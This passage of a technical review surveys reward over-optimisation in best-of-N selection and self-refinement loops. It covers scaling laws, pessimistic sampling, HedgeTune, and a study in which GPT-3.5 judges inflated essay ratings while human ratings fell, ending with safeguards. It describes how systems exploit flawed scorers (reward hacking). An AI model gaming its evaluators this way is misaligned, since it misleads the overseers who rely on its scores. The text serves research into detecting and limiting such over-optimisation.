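| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

Sixteen samples achieve 90% of the largest possible gain, so stopping well before the peak loses little of it here. The decline after the peak is also slow, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N.

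Independent noise alone would not produce a decline like this. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, a response that scores 3 points above average is on average 1.5 points above average in true quality. The other half of the difference is noise, but a higher score still means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues conclude that their proxies must have had some other kind of error, or noise that breaks these assumptions.

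Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger base model gained less from selection than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer models and examined how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the training data. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. In their mathematical model, M comparisons and a divergence budget K allow an average gain of at most

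σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget no longer raises this ceiling and only adds to the risk of over-optimisation. At p = 1%, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling from 3.3σ to 3.9σ. A scaling law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments.

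Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence budget grow like ln(pM). The divergence of best-of-N is roughly ln N − 1, so by this rule ten times as many comparisons would justify about ten times as many samples. This may be optimistic, because the procedure they prove to work supports only about three times as many.

### Rare responses and average error

Aouad and colleagues limit what a given amount of data can achieve. Huang and colleagues instead take the reward model as given and ask how much its average error can hurt. Their lower bound on the shortfall from a better target model, described in the first section, applies to any selection procedure. For best-of-N, they also prove an upper bound on the expected shortfall. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, it has the form

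C · ln(1/ε)/N + √(N · ε²),

up to constant factors. C measures how poorly the base model covers the target's responses, and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's responses. The first term falls as N increases, because a larger sample is more likely to contain something good. The second rises because a larger sample is also more likely to contain something overrated.

A simple case shows where the second term comes from. Suppose the reward model overrates one kind of response by Δ and scores everything else correctly. If this kind has probability 1/N, the mean squared error is Δ²/N, and setting that equal to ε² gives Δ = ε√N. With a large N, best-of-N draws at least one such response 63% of the time and can lose up to Δ by choosing it. At ε = 0.01, a response that turns up once in 100 draws can be overrated by 0.1. One that turns up once in 10,000 draws can be overrated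 by 1, the full scale, without raising the mean squared error. Testing the reward model on a few hundred ordinary responses would probably miss this rarer error.

If we ignore constants and the logarithm, the bound for C = 3 and ε = 0.01 is 0.23 at N = 16, 0.13 at N = 71 and 0.32 at N = 1,000. Only the shape of this curve is meaningful. Even at the best N, the guarantee shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), whereas the lower bound shrinks in proportion to ε. Reducing ε a thousandfold would therefore improve the best-of-N guarantee only a hundredfold. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases best-of-N does no better than this guarantee.

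Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much a high score can raise a response's probability. It aims to sample from

π(y | x) · max{0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β},

where β sets the degree of caution and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose four equally likely responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and β is 0.25. Then λ is 0.3, and the method returns them with probabilities of 0%, 10%, 30% and 60%. Best-of-N with many samples would almost always return the last one.

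The program first estimates λ from a set of samples. It then goes through samples one by one and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, (r − λ)/β. No response can become more than roughly 1/β times as likely as under the base model, however many samples the program draws. At β = 0.25, the queries with the false comment could rise from 1% to about 4%, instead of dominating the output. The same limit applies to good responses, so a right answer with a 2% chance could reach only about 8%. A smaller β raises the limit for both.

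Huang and colleagues prove that this method can match the lower bound up to constant factors, and that its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. However, the best β depends on C and ε, which users rarely know.

The pessimistic method's advantage is less clear in experiments. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, generated 8,192 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, which was not statistically significant. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues chose its best β but fixed N for best-of-N at a value where over-optimisation was likely.

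### When tuned best-of-N is optimal

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N. They measure success by win rate against the base model, and the reward model's error by how often it ranks two of the base model's responses in the wrong order. They prove that best-of-N achieves the best possible performance if this error is small and N is well chosen.

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of failure. Suppose one selected reply is slightly too curt and another recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, and both lose to a typical reply. Each counts as one loss in the win rate, but the second may lower the average true reward far more. A guarantee about average reward therefore has to allow for rare, very bad choices, whose severity does not affect a guarantee about win rate. Sriraman and Block also show that a small pairwise error does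 not ensure a small loss of average reward.

They defend their choice of measure by noting that reward models usually learn from comparisons. Doubling every score changes the mean squared error but not which response best-of-N selects. Win rate is a natural measure for chat, where people only say which reply they prefer, but it is less suitable when a few mistakes could do most of the harm.

If every answer is either right or wrong, the two measures of success agree, and Huang and colleagues find that tuned best-of-N is close to optimal. Most of their experiments used such tasks, which helps explain why the pessimistic method gained so little.

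Both papers also agree that too large an N leads to over-optimisation. In the invented SQL example, the reward model almost always orders two random queries correctly, yet best-of-256 usually returns an incorrect query. Sriraman and Block propose their own variant of best-of-N, which penalises a response only to the extent that its probability exceeds a chosen multiple of its probability under the base model. They prove that its performance doesn't decline as N grows, and that the method of Huang and colleagues can do arbitrarily worse when success is measured by win rate.

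### Choosing how hard to optimise

These results give a value of N only if the user knows how accurate the reward model is. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, estimate this accuracy from a sample of responses that a trusted evaluator has also scored. The evaluator could be a stronger judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, works as follows for best-of-N.

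1. The reward model and the trusted evaluator score the same responses.
2. The program converts each reward score into a percentile u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.
3. It finds the N at which the average true reward stops rising, by solving ∫ r*(u) · (1 + N ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0, where r*(u) is the true reward at percentile u.

In the SQL example, r* is 1 for percentiles between 0.69 and 0.99 and 0 elsewhere, and the equation gives N = 10, the peak in the first table. The developer has to do this only once for a given base model, reward model and type of request.

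The method relies on a theorem that, as N increases, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which appears to be too general. Suppose the top 0.1% of queries by score are right, the next 9.9% wrong, the next 21% right and the rest wrong. Best-of-N then succeeds 21% of the time at N = 1, 44% at N = 5, 5% at N = 50 and 63% at N = 1,000, so the success rate changes direction twice. This pattern may be uncommon, but it is a reason to check several values of N instead of trusting a single solution.

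Khalaf and colleagues also study a softer selection rule, which returns response i with probability proportional to exp(λ · rᵢ). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. In a test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, they made the reward model wrong only about the top 5% of responses. With about 50 or more samples, the softer rule with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N.

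They then trained small proxy reward models with 44 million parameters on labels from a larger one. Tuning N or λ again avoided the decline where it occurred. Where a proxy was always at odds with the true reward, the best choice was to ignore the proxy. The base model in these tests had only 1.4 billion parameters. Any systematic error in the trusted evaluator would also affect the chosen N or λ.

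### Ratings that rise without the quality

All of this theory assumes that every draft comes from the same distribution, so it does not cover loops that feed a score or critique back into the prompt. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, studied such a loop with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each run, one model acted as both judge and author. The judge rated an essay from 1 to 10 on several criteria and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote the essay using this feedback.

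The researchers started from 23 personal essays for college applications and ran five rounds of revision. The author and the judge each had access to either one or three earlier rounds, which makes four combinations and 92 runs per model. Three human raters then graded each essay by the same criteria, and none saw two versions from the same run.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but then the judge's ratings climbed well above the human ones. In the last round, the human ratings fell while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of ratings kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, the human ratings either stopped improving after the first revision or declined in the last few rounds. GPT-4's ratings were also too high, but the gap was smaller and the human ratings rose in the later rounds.

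One GPT-3.5 run that Pan and colleagues print shows how little a revision may need to change to earn a higher rating.

| Criterion | Original | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Depth | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Details | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Originality | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Conventions | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

After the first revision, the judge's feedback was to add more reflection on how the experience had shaped the writer's leadership. The second revision reworded the opening paragraph and added two general sentences about trust and motivation at the end, and the rating for depth rose from 7 to 9. The third revision left the text essentially unchanged, but the rating for details fell from 9 to 7. A single judge's ratings can evidently contain both random and systematic errors.

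In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the judge's inflated ratings depended on its context as well as its weights. They suggest that the author and judge exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model, but this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5's ratings stayed close to the human ones when it rated each essay without the earlier conversation. When the author and judge were given the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's ratings clearly exceeded the human ones, and more so with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. A judge with its earlier advice in the prompt may reward the author for following it, whether or not the essay improves, but the experiment doesn't test this.

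The study covers one task and two models that are now several generations old. The smaller gap with GPT-4 might mean that stronger models are less vulnerable, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Shao and colleagues' 2025 model tended to approve its own flawed proofs, but this is at most indirect support for the same effect in newer models, because it doesn't show that repeated revision inflates ratings.

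### Whether feedback speeds up exploitation

There is good theoretical reason to expect a loop to exploit a flawed scorer faster than selection does, because the factor-of-N limit on best-of-N does not apply to a loop. Suppose the scorer's preference for the false comment shows up in the critique or in the draft labelled "best", and this raises the chance that a revision includes the comment from 1% to 30%. One draft and three revisions then produce at least one query with the comment 66% of the time, compared with 4% for four independent drafts. Feedback can raise the chance of a good response in the same way, which is why a loop finds good responses efficiently.

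Written feedback might worsen the effect of a scorer's systematic errors, because a critique can describe the scorer's preferences directly. Test-Time Preference Optimization prompts the base model to infer those preferences. A ranking of two drafts probably reveals less about them than a critique does, though the drafts may still contain a feature the scorer overrates.

The evidence for faster exploitation is much weaker than the argument for it. Pan and colleagues found a gap within five rounds, but they did not test the same judge selecting among independently written essays. Their judge supplied scores and critiques together, so it is also unclear which caused the problem. The same judge gave more accurate ratings without the conversation, so selection with a fresh judge might have done better, but that is a conjecture.

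Gao and colleagues compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights in many small steps. Reinforcement learning needed a larger divergence before the gold score peaked. When optimisation was measured by proxy score instead of divergence, the two methods looked similar, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Repeated optimisation is therefore not always more harmful than selection, but a loop that works through the prompt may behave differently from either method.

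To settle whether a loop relies more on the scorer's errors than best-of-N does, researchers could run both with the same base model and scorer and have people or a much better evaluator rate the results. They would then compare true quality at equal scores and at equal compute. Lower quality from the loop at equal scores would mean that it relies more on the scorer's errors, whereas lower quality at equal compute might only mean that the loop optimised further.

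### Safeguards

The most direct protection is a second evaluator that is not used in the loop. If the scorer's ratings keep rising while the second evaluator's fall, the developer should stop the loop or change the scorer. The second evaluator has to make different mistakes from the scorer, and two reward models trained on similar data may make the same ones. If a program also uses the second evaluator to pick responses, the search can begin to exploit its errors too.

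Chakraborty and colleagues ran this kind of check on Iterative Agent Decoding (IAD), using Sketch2Code's text and image scores, which the loop did not optimise. The table gives the scores for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| Pages generated | Layout (optimised) | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, without IAD | 17.9 | 17.5 | 10.8 |
| Two | 24.8 | 23.0 | 15.3 |
| Four | 26.0 | 24.1 | 17.0 |
| Six | 26.8 | 24.9 | 19.1 |

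All three scores rose together, and when Chakraborty and colleagues used the text or image score as the verifier, the other scores also improved. This is good evidence that the loop did not improve the layout at the expense of text or images. It is a weak test of over-optimisation in general, because all three scores measure overlap with the same correct page and would miss faults that don't affect that overlap, such as a button that doesn't work. Six pages are also few compared with the sample sizes at which best-of-N usually declines. A learned reward model leaves more room for systematic error than these overlap scores do.

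Giving the critic a fresh context takes little effort, and the GPT-3.5 experiments directly support it. The critic would receive the request, the criteria and the current draft, but not its earlier advice. It could then no longer check whether the author had followed that advice, and it might repeat suggestions that had already failed. The evidence is also limited, because the judge with a fresh context in Pan and colleagues' study only rated the essays and did not guide their revision. Its ratings might also become too high if a loop optimised for them.

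Limiting the number of rounds works even when nobody knows what the scorer gets wrong. In the essay experiments, human raters saw most of GPT-3.5's improvement after one revision. The best-of-N curve also suggests that stopping a little early loses less than one might expect. But no single limit suits every scorer, and a long critique can change a response more in one round than several scores would. Having people rate a small sample after each round would be a better way to decide when to stop than a fixed rule.

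Penalties for leaving the base model's distribution have the strongest theoretical support, but that support applies to selection among independent drafts, and even there the form of the penalty matters. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. They also note that a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a model's behaviour with little divergence.

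In a revision loop, a program could compute each revision's probability under the base model, given the original prompt, and reject those that are too unlikely. This requires access to the base model's token probabilities. It also works against the purpose of feedback, because the base model rarely writes the right answer to a hard request. A cutoff strict enough to exclude a rare response that the scorer overrates may therefore exclude the correct one too.
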